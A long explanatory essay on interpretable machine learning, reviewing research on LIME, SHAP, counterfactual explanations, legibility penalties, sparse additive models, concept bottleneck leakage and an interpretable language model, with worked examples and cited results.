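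Elimination is harder to apply than its formula makes it look. With 20 supposedly irrelevant features, there are over a million combinations to remove. It is also unclear what removing a feature means. A loan model can't run without a salary, so the tester has to substitute a different salary, and the result may depend on which one they choose. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that replacing parts of a picture with grey makes grey areas look unimportant, while blurring the picture makes the model appear to ignore colour.

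In the SHAP example, someone who dismissed x because of its tiny score could test that decision by drawing x at random. The network's answer would then change half the time, so the explanation fails elimination even though its scores add up correctly.

Prob is more lenient, especially when read as an average. The formula requires the probability to exceed t for every x, but researchers usually report an average over many cases. The one-split tree agrees with the network on 95% of cases, so it passes on average when t is 0.9, but it fails the formula as written because it never agrees with the network on the rare group. Sullivan thinks prob may suit engineers looking for faults in a model, but people affected by a decision may want the actual reason for it, not the most probable one.

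### How LIME and SHAP do on these rules

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP both fail map. Whether they pass a probabilistic version depends on the threshold, and even 0.8 may be too low to support a claim about causes. The main evidence is a 2019 test in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower.

An earlier paper by the same team gives some reason to doubt that that number is a limit. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec fit sets of if-then rules to a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. Their rules reached about 85% agreement with the network using an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the rival methods needed at least 20 to do as well. The 85% was therefore one point on a trade-off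 between length and agreement, for one network and one dataset. It is also seven to nine years old, so it is weak evidence about methods or models in use now.

Failing the map rule is also a weak objection to LIME, which aims to match the black box only near one input. The elimination rule is more relevant, but there is little evidence on it, and in 2024 Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. There is some indirect evidence. Some researchers hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, and others found that small changes to an input could greatly change its explanation. Deliberate attacks show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

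So nobody has shown that LIME and SHAP routinely distort difference-makers, or that they preserve them. Without that evidence, we can't call these methods "harmless" under the three conditions in the previous section. The ideal gas law counts as harmless because physicists worked out where it holds, and nobody has done the equivalent work for most explanations of this kind.

Lakkaraju and Caruana's paper also shows why testing users is separate from testing the method. In an online study with 33 participants, those who saw the team's rules answered 94.5% of questions correctly. But the questions were about what followed from the rules on the screen, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to count as healthy. The score shows that people could read the rules, which they could presumably do just as well where the rules disagreed with the network.

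### Advice that hides the reason

Each counterfactual explanation is true of the model, but Sullivan argues that these explanations still idealize, because someone has to choose which of many possible counterfactuals to present. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) supports the claim that there can be many. It divides counterfactuals into necessary and sufficient reasons, and proves that necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous.

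The right choice depends on the purpose. Wachter and colleagues gave three purposes: helping people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, which researchers call recourse. An explanation for recourse has to mention something the person can change, such as their debts. If the person's race or gender made the biggest difference, an explanation for recourse has to leave out the main reason for the decision.

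The member of the rare group is an example of how this can happen without a false statement. Suppose that people can change x but not their group. A lender who wants to help will tell the applicant that the answer would have been "yes" if x had been "no". This is true, and changing x would work. But the applicant never learns that someone outside the group with the same x would have got a "yes", and so sees no reason to complain of discrimination.

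Sullivan accepts leaving out the reason if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision. In practice, people often confuse the two. Several research teams tested their recourse methods by asking how well users understood the model's decisions, when they should have tested whether users could act on the advice.

Lenders may also have reasons to keep the distinction vague. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, describes a grey area between accidental and deliberate deception, in which people know a method's limitations and ignore or exploit them. A lender that shows only the convenient counterfactual could be in this grey area.

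Recourse also turns a model-model question into a model-world question. To understand a decision, a person only needs to know how the model responds when one number changes and the others stay the same. But a person who changes one thing in real life often changes others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income will also have spent less time with their current employer, and the model may count that against them. Sullivan says good advice therefore needs a model of how the features cause one another, and that most recourse methods don't attempt one, though at least one team has tried to work with incomplete causal knowledge. Barocas and colleagues add that the advice assumes the lender's model will stay the same. If the lender retrains it before the applicant returns, following the advice exactly may not be enough.

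### Using several methods together

Sullivan suggests that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals might succeed together where each fails alone, as in multiple-model idealization. Each could be right about one aspect of the black box, and a model designed to fool one method might not fool the rest. There is some evidence for this, since attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

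Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and LIME and SHAP are close relatives. Lundberg and Lee showed that both explain a decision with a formula of the form

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

where each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and each φ is a score. With a particular weighting of the altered copies and no complexity penalty, LIME's procedure produces SHAP's scores. A formula like this can't express that the effect of one feature depends on another, so both methods can miss the same interaction.

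Counterfactuals don't rely on that formula, which makes them a better check. For the group member, the counterfactual about x shows that SHAP's score of −0.025 can't mean x was irrelevant. An auditor learns this from the conflict between the two explanations, and would miss it after merging them into one ranking of features. Sullivan thinks that researchers still need a way to weigh conflicting explanations, and that showing several to ordinary users can confuse them. Using several explanations therefore suits engineers auditing a model better than applicants reading a letter from a bank.

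### Explaining a model to learn about the world

Scientists increasingly use these methods to study whatever a model was trained on. For example, they train a network to predict a disease, then explain the network in the hope of learning about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a highly reliable model and a highly faithful explanation are not enough to justify this step. Reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither tests whether the model reaches its answers the way the world produces the outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that an explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, but only with support from theory or other evidence.

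They apply the argument even to a model that is right about every possible input, since two models can give identical outputs by different means. The network in the running example might check whether exactly one of x and group membership is "yes", while in the world group membership comes first and determines what x does. A faithful explanation of the network would then be wrong about the world. The argument seems correct for questions about mechanism, but it is less convincing for someone who only wants to know how the outcome would respond if x or group membership changed, because they can already learn that from the model's outputs.

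No real model comes with such a guarantee, and Oh and Jin give examples from medical imaging where this matters. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers happened to predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

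The explanations presented the markers the same way they presented signs of lung disease. The researchers could tell the two apart only because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but it would not expose a misleading feature that predicts the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that patients' positioning for an X-ray could be such a feature, since part of it was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If sick and healthy patients always lie differently, a network that detects posture will make the same predictions as one that detects disease. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature the network uses, but the ordinary data will not contain one. Researchers would have to add signs of disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or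 find a ward that positions every patient the same way.

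## What do predictors lose when they are trained to be simple?

A legibility penalty can change a network's decisions, whereas LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations do not. If the penalty removes something the network needs to predict well, people get worse predictions, even if they are easy to explain.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted neural networks whose predictions a person could work out by hand. People can follow a small decision tree, so they penalised networks that only a large tree could imitate. Their method, tree regularization, repeats four steps during training:

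1. Run the network on the training examples and fit a decision tree to its yes-or-no predictions, ignoring the real outcomes.
2. Count the tests that each example passes through in the tree, and take the average. This is the average path length.
3. Estimate how the path length depends on the network's weights. Training needs to know which small changes in the weights would reduce the penalty, but a small change usually leaves the tree exactly as it was, until the tree suddenly switches to another shape. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to predict the path length from the first network's weights. This gives a smooth estimate that training can follow.
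4. Add λ times this estimate to the task loss, and adjust the first network's weights to reduce the total.

Wu and colleagues chose path length over the total number of tests because an accurate tree may need long branches for a few unusual cases. In the earlier invented example, the outcome equals x except in a rare group with 5% of the cases. The fully accurate tree has three splits, but each person passes through only two. If the task loss is the share of errors, the total to minimise is 0.05 + λ for the one-split tree and 2λ for the accurate one. Training therefore drops the exception when λ exceeds 0.05, twice the threshold for a penalty on the number of splits.

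Wu and colleagues tested the method on records of 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV, and on speech from 630 people. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the sepsis data, at path lengths of 2 to 10, networks trained with the method scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with standard penalties on weight size. They also scored higher than decision trees trained directly on the data.

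Those comparisons are between models of similar complexity, so they don't show that a model can be made simpler without losing accuracy. On the speech data, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, 2021) could only shorten the path from 60 to 30 before losing too much accuracy, and they acknowledge that nobody can follow a tree that long. But on four standard datasets, including one on income and one on wine quality, the unpenalised network did poorly because it had learned accidental patterns in the training examples. A version of the tree penalty gave the best test scores on all four.

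### The cases where network and tree disagree

The penalised networks agreed with their trees on about 85–90% of test examples. For individual outcomes, agreement ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for several others. Wu and colleagues don't want perfect agreement, because they hope the network will do better than the tree on difficult cases. They point out that a user can run both and see whether the tree accounts for a particular prediction.

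When the network and the tree disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of cases, and the network is right in a share q of those, the network's accuracy exceeds the tree's by d(2q − 1). With 19% disagreement, a network that is right in 70% of the disputed cases is 7.6 percentage points more accurate than the tree. If it is right in half of them, the hospital could use the tree and lose no accuracy on average. A fidelity score gives d but not q, and it doesn't show which patients the two disagree about.

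The tree is also harder to learn from when it disagrees with the network. A sepsis specialist noticed that the tree for predicting deaths in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to others who had it. Wu and colleagues say that this led to useful ideas about variables missing from the data. However, the network and the tree agreed less on deaths in hospital than on any other outcome, so the odd pattern may have been in the tree but not in the network.

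The penalty can also sacrifice a whole group. If doctors divide patients by severity, Wu and colleagues warn, the network may reduce its penalty by giving everyone in one group the same prediction. Their remedy is to fit a separate tree in each of several regions that experts define in advance, such as five types of intensive-care unit, and to penalise only the largest of the average path lengths:

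Ω = max(Ω₁, …, Ω_R)

If the rare group in the invented example is a region of its own, each region needs only one test of x. The largest path length is then 1 whether or not the network reverses the answer for the rare group, so dropping the exception no longer reduces the penalty. But to make the group its own region, someone has to know about it before training starts.

### Training a network to suit its explanation

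In 2020 Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, applied a similar idea to local explanations like LIME's, which fit a linear formula to a model around one input. Their method, ExpO, penalises a network for being hard to explain in this way. For each training example, the program draws random points nearby, runs the network on them and fits the best linear formula to the outputs. The penalty R is the mean squared difference between the formula and the network, and training minimises

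L(f) + γR(f)

where γ does the same job as λ.

On seven datasets with numerical outcomes, the main version of ExpO reduced the error of explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. Prediction error fell on three of the datasets and stayed about the same on the others. Accuracy also did not change in a test on deaths in hospital. Plumb and colleagues then asked people to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, guided by explanations. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO network and 11.5 with an ordinary one.

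These are good results on the model-model question, but fidelity can rise either because someone has found a better explanation of the same network or because the network has changed to fit the explanation. ExpO and tree regularization both change the network. In the invented example, a one-split tree has 95% fidelity to the network that has learned the exception. A penalty that removes the exception from the network raises fidelity to 100% but lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 95%, because the network is now wrong about the rare group, as the tree already was.

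With ExpO the change can be gradual. Suppose the true outcome is x², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model can be any curve ax² + b. Plumb and colleagues drew their nearby points with a standard deviation of 0.5. At that distance, the best linear formula misses the model by a mean squared error of 0.125a². The model's own prediction error, with the best choice of b, is 2(1 − a)². The total to minimise is

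2(1 − a)² + 0.125γa²

which is smallest at a = 16/(16 + γ). If γ is 16, a is one half. The explanation error falls by three quarters, while the prediction error rises from zero to a quarter of the outcome's variance. The explanations have become more accurate about a model with half the real curvature.

Plumb and colleagues found no such loss on their datasets, perhaps because flatter functions fitted the data about as well. But the explanations still changed. For one house in a standard dataset, the explanation error fell from 1.15 with the ordinary network to 0.02 with the ExpO network. In the ordinary network's explanation, crime had a small negative effect on the predicted price and property tax had a larger one. In the ExpO network's explanation, the effect of crime rounded to zero and the effect of tax was two thirds smaller. A reader could wrongly conclude that crime doesn't affect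 house prices, when the explanation only shows that the ExpO network barely responds to crime near this house. The two networks predict prices about equally well, so comparing their accuracy can't show which is right about crime.

### Sparse models and small groups

Some models are simple by design. An additive model gives each input feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

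People can read a generalized additive model (GAM) one curve at a time. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of training such models. Two of the methods built the curves from many small trees and differed mainly in how they chose which feature to work on next. The dense version went through all the features in turn. The sparse version always picked the feature that reduced the error most, so it relied heavily on a few strong features.

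The two predictors had almost the same AUC, 0.930 and 0.928, on census data used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. They differed more in cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

| Census group | People | Dense model's loss | Sparse model's loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 5% |
| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | 5% |
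| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.309 | 0.326 | 6% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 7% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 19% |

Sparsity hurt every group here, and the two smallest groups most. Chang and colleagues also removed only race from the dense model, which isolates the effect of one missing feature. The overall loss rose by only 0.15%, but the loss for American Indians and Eskimos rose by 5.6%.

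The results for COMPAS, the reoffending data from Florida, are weaker evidence. The sparse model's loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them. For the 11 Native American defendants, its loss was 2.3% lower.

The COMPAS models show more clearly how sparsity affected what people could learn. The dense model showed an effect of race, while the sparse one showed almost none. Chang and colleagues argue that a sparse model can hide a racial pattern by absorbing it through correlated features, such as postcode. The sparse model's curves correctly show that it makes little direct use of race, but they are poor evidence that the data contain no racial pattern.

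Favouring smooth or flat curves can also hide patterns in the data. In intensive-care data, the dense tree-based model showed the risk of death dipping at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. A model built from smooth curves missed the dips, as did FLAM, which penalises changes in a curve and therefore tends to produce flat ones.

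But detail can also be false. Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from known curves, then checked how well each method recovered those curves. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the tree-based models still put a jump in it at 225. Across several datasets and five kinds of true curve, Chang and colleagues scored each method by its worst result, on a scale where 100 matched the best method and 0 the worst. FLAM averaged 54, the dense model 38 and the sparse tree-based model 23. FLAM and the sparse model concentrate on few features to a similar degree, so sparsity alone cannot explain the difference between them.

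### A theorem about simple rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a simple rule for choosing people can always be improved in both efficiency and equity. In their model, an organisation ranks applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D, and admits them from the top. Efficiency is the average suitability of those it admits, and equity is the share who come from D.

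A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest, as a decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average suitability as their score. The theorem assumes that:

- two applicants with the same features are equally suitable, whichever group they belong to;
- the ratio of A to D applicants rises with every step up in suitability;
- the organisation knows each cell's true average, and no two averages coincide by chance;
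- at least one cell mixes people of different suitability.

Then for every simple rule there is another rule that is at least as efficient and equitable whatever share of applicants the organisation admits, and strictly better on both for some share.

A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows how. A college has 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group D. In group A, 70% have strong grades and 60% have strong essays. In group D, 30% have strong grades and 40% have strong essays. Grades and essays are independent within each group. Only students who are strong in both will do well, which makes 210 from A and 60 from D. The college has 270 places, and when a rule ranks applicants equally, the college chooses among them at random.

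| Rule | Admitted students strong in both | Admitted students from D |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 146 | 81 |
| First the D applicants strong in both, then grades | 160 | 103 |
| Grades and group membership | 162 | 0 |
| Grades and essays | 270 | 60 |

The second rule beats the grades-only rule on both counts because it lets the 60 strongest applicants from D stand out from everyone else with good grades.

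The third rule illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main result, that simplifying a rule can create an incentive to discriminate. Among applicants with strong grades, 60% of those from group A also have strong essays, against 40% of those from group D. A college that ignores essays and only wants the best students therefore has a reason to prefer group A. If it read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would add no information.

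The most accurate rule may not be the fairest. With all the information, the college admits 60 students from D, fewer than the 81 it admits on grades alone. A rule that is both fairer and more accurate than grades alone has to treat applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid. It also has to use the essays, so a college that dropped them to save money can't use it. The theorem guarantees no minimum improvement, and the construction in its proof often moves only a tiny fraction of the applicants.

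The assumption about disadvantage is also stronger than it may look. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which A has the higher average suitability but D has more of the very best applicants. In that example, one simple rule can't be improved in both efficiency and equity, and adding group membership to an even simpler rule helps D.

### When many models are equally good

The college in the theorem knows the true average of every cell. Real organisations estimate averages from limited data, and a detailed rule may have so few people in each cell that its estimates are mostly noise. This gives simple models a better chance than the theorem suggests. It also helps if, as Rudin and colleagues argue, many problems have a large number of about equally accurate models, some of them readable. They call the whole collection the Rashomon set, after a film whose characters give conflicting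 accounts of the same crime. Formally, it contains every model whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

If the set is large, it contains some complex model along with every model sufficiently close to it. If simple models can approximate complex ones that closely, the set must also contain at least one simple model. Both conditions can fail when the outcome depends on an intricate pattern with little noise, because few models then come near the best score and a short tree may not approximate any of them.

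Computing the whole set is usually impractical, so Rudin and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, training several very different kinds of model and checking whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the set is probably large, and a simple member is worth searching for.

Across ten datasets, Chang and colleagues' best additive models averaged an AUC of 0.866, the same as boosted trees that could combine features freely. Logistic regression, which fits only straight lines, averaged 0.853. On one of the intensive-care datasets, however, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) scored 0.860 and the best additive model only 0.835. The additive form doesn't seem to have hurt performance on most of these datasets, but it probably missed a real combination of features on that one.

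Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used small networks, but later results also vary with the problem. In Eshbaugh's 2025 study of insurance costs, a network clearly beat a linear model fitted directly to the data. The constrained language models that Barbiero and colleagues built in 2026, however, matched opaque ones.

Even a small tolerance ε can allow large errors in a small group. If the loss is the overall error rate, the one-split tree in the invented example belongs to the Rashomon set whenever ε is at least 0.05, although it is wrong about everyone in the rare group. Showing that a simple model loses nothing requires comparing it with the best complex models within each group that matters, using enough cases to detect a difference. A group of 11 people may be too small for this comparison.

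Models with similar accuracy can also support different conclusions about the world. On COMPAS, no model scored higher than the sparse additive model, which had an AUC of 0.745. Its curve for race was almost flat, while the smooth-curve model, with an AUC of 0.743, showed a strong effect of race. In another pair of similarly accurate models, only one showed the risk of reoffending rising with the length of a defendant's stay in custody. A court that only wanted predictions could use any of these models and lose almost no accuracy on average, but a researcher who wanted to know whether race or time in custody matters would have to compare the curves across many accurate models and look for other evidence where they conflict.

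## What happens when a model must reason in human concepts?

Small trees and additive models are readable only if their inputs already mean something to people, as age and blood pressure do. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a rule about individual pixels would tell a doctor nothing. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed putting the readable quantities in the middle of the network instead. One part of the network, g, maps the image x to a score for each of a list of named concepts, such as "bone spurs". A second part, f, predicts the answer, such as the severity of a patient's arthritis, from those scores alone:

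ŷ = f(g(x))

People can read and correct the scores. If a radiologist sees bone spurs that the network missed, they can set that score to 1, and f will produce a new prediction.

The training examples need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. There are three ways to use them:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
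- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, by minimising L_task + λ · L_concept.

L_task is the error on the answer and L_concept is the error on the concepts, so in joint training L_concept is a legibility penalty. Koh and colleagues found that all three versions predicted about as well as standard networks. That would mean the models became readable with almost no loss of accuracy, provided their predictions depended on what the concepts mean.

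### One score, two meanings

Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens, which appear equally often in its photographs, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so f should be right only half the time. But g produces a number between 0 and 1, not a yes or no. Suppose it gives crows 0.83 and ravens 0.71. Both scores mean "probably black", and the difference between them has nothing to do with wing colour, but f can learn to answer "crow" whenever the score is above 0.77 and be right every time.

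Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines one form of it using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if its score reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. In this example, the score is enough to identify the species, even though the true concept carries no information about it.

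Joint training can reward leakage. The usual concept loss is −ln s when a concept that is present gets a score of s. If g gave every bird 0.83, the average concept loss would be 0.186. Lowering the ravens' scores to 0.71 raises it to 0.264, but f's loss falls from 0.693, the loss from guessing between two equally likely birds, to almost zero. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 8.9. Even a larger λ may not prevent leakage, because a smaller gap between the scores raises the concept loss less. Scores of 0.83 and 0.82 would lower the total loss for any λ up to about 114, if f can detect so small a difference.

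Leakage can also make correct information harmful. A user who sees that a raven's wings are black might change the black-wings score from 0.71 to 1. The new score is above 0.77, so the prediction changes from "raven" to "crow".

### Leakage in experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. Using 36,369 knee X-rays, they predicted a standard grade of osteoarthritis through each of ten clinical concepts in turn, and compared the results with predictions from that concept's true value. The true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained bottlenecks had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Independently trained bottlenecks had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as with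 the true values.

Leakage can occur even in sequential training, where g learns without any information about the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were "no" for every image, so they could not help separate odd digits from even ones. But when f learned from g's scores, it separated them with 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%.

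This happens because the score depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary between "yes" and "no", and images at different distances also differ in other ways. The "is a 4" score was strongly correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined 100 meaningless concepts by dividing the images at random according to their pixel values, and the scores for these predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy.

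Leakage gets worse if an important concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data in which the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, and gave the bottleneck only two of them. A network that used the true values of those two concepts could only guess when they disagreed, so it was right 75% of the time. Jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90% at the lower settings of λ, and each of their two concept scores partly predicted the missing concept.

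People who use such a model to learn about the world can also draw the wrong conclusions. On another artificial dataset, the true concepts predicted the outcome with only 74.5% accuracy, where always choosing the more common answer would have given about 60%. A bottleneck was 95.9% accurate and an ordinary network 99.3%, so someone who saw only those two figures could wrongly conclude that the concepts account for almost everything that determines the outcome. Changing the function that produced g's scores lowered the bottleneck's accuracy to 89.5%, although the data and the concepts were the same. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example, in which a useful score for "increased tremors" does not show that tremors are related to Parkinson's disease in the data.

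Independent training does not reward f for using leaked information, but g may still detect a concept in an unexpected way. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for the concept "wing pattern" in photographs of birds. With both independent and joint training, the maps covered the whole bird. In that dataset all birds of one species have the same concept labels, so a network can recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the wing pattern from the species. They caution that the saliency methods may be unsuited to the task.

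### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which are either yes or no, so 0.83 and 0.71 both become "yes". In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared hard concepts with the usual soft ones on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts.

| Bottleneck | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
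|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.7% | 81.4% |

With λ at 0.01, the network almost never got a bird's full list of concepts right, but it still identified the species 82% of the time. The list it displayed therefore poorly explained how it reached the answer.

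The network in the last row predicts the concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions to make later ones. It can learn, for example, that an animal with fur does not have scales, which a network that predicts each concept separately cannot express. This brought accuracy to within one percentage point of the best leaky model. Training took about five times as much computing time on the birds and seven times as much on a set of hospital records.

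Leakage doesn't explain all of the difference in concept accuracy. The independently trained soft model also got all the concepts right only 48% of the time, though its training didn't reward leakage. The hard models also trained for more than twice as many passes through the data. Corrections give clearer evidence of leakage. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard models and the independent soft model improved, while the sequential and joint soft models got worse.

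Hard concepts can still carry unintended information if there are enough of them. In the test with random concepts, 100 meaningless yes-or-no labels predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) proposes a different remedy, which penalises any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself.

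Neither method can supply a concept that is missing from the list. To compensate, designers often add a side channel, which consists of extra unnamed units that carry information from the input to the prediction. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that this improves performance but reintroduces leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed unit to a bottleneck with two of three concepts, the unit did not consistently represent the third, and it sometimes carried information about the other two.

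Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. In a bird test with only 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of species. Adding 500 unnamed units raised this to 73.3%, with almost no loss in how well the network predicted the named concepts. Networks with this many unnamed units had stopped responding usefully to corrections under ordinary joint training. Espinosa Zarlenga restored the response by adding another term to the objective:

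L_int = the average error on the answer when every named concept has its true value

The term pushes f to use the corrected concepts, so the unnamed units need to supply only what the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the representation preserves all the relevant information that the concepts miss and keeps the information about each named concept in the part that a correction changes.

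Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each network used for each species. The network with unnamed units shared an average of 4.31 of the five with the non-leaky network. Two non-leaky networks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, so the named concepts seem to play much the same role in both designs. But the comparison leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information that the named concepts don't contain.

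Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky network cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the model-model question with the model-world question. The scores for the 22 concepts completely determine the non-leaky network's prediction, so they can explain that prediction even when it is wrong, though they can't fully explain which species the bird belongs to.

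A side channel is less likely to mislead if users know how much depends on it. Havasi and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which divides the information the concepts give about the answer by the information the concepts and input give together. Suppose the photographs show four species equally often, two with black wings and two with white. If the photographs fully identify the species, "black wings" supplies one of the two bits needed, and the score is 0.5. Havasi and colleagues also let users switch off the side channel and get a less accurate prediction based on the named concepts.

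The remaining remedy is a more complete list of concepts. This is expensive because someone has to label every training example, and designers may not know in advance which concepts a task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that methods that generate concepts automatically still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Completeness also doesn't prevent leakage. The jointly trained soft models leaked even though the 112 bird concepts were complete by Havasi and colleagues' measure.

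### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A language model must handle far more subjects than a bird classifier. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They built concepts into its training partly because the features researchers extract from a finished network may not be the ones it computes with.

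To get the concepts, they used another language model to tag 44 million passages of text. They merged about 500 million tags into a list of over 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator to label the training text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words and can fill in several at once. Just before the output, an ordinary language model has a list of numbers, h, that it converts directly into a score for every possible word. Steerling-8B splits h into three parts:

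h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of about three times as many unnamed ones, and ε is a remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score for any word y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the set of weights for that word. The contribution of each concept to the score is therefore exact.

Madsen and colleagues compared small models with and without the concept parts, over a thousandfold range in the amount of computing used. The concept parts reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as scale increased. The smallest models are a poor guide to the effect in larger ones, because the concept parts made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times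 as much computing. That is a good result for a readable model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concept parts, because the models also differed in how much training they had.

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution, which assigns each word or concept its share of an output, faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the word or concept.
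- **Validity:** the change is of a kind that the model's training covered.

For example, if "sports" contributes 1.2 to the score for "goal", removing that contribution should lower the score by 1.2. Steerling-8B meets this condition exactly for changes made at the final sum. The same arithmetic doesn't predict the effect of a change earlier in the network, because that change passes through more layers before it reaches the sum.

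A test that removes a feature, such as a salary, has to replace it with something, and validity addresses this problem. Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden words, so hiding a word produces the kind of input it was trained on. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues require changes to stay within the values that occurred in training.

A leaky concept can pass both tests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution can correctly predict the effect of removing it, even though the label describes only part of what is removed. They therefore count a model as inherently interpretable only if the descriptions are also accurate and the concepts account for enough of the output.

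To limit leakage, they replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels at least half the time during training. They also penalised correlation between the named and unnamed parts, which helps show how much each part contributes to an output. The penalty may not prevent leakage, because two quantities can depend on each other without being correlated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that image networks still leaked after training had removed the correlations between their units.

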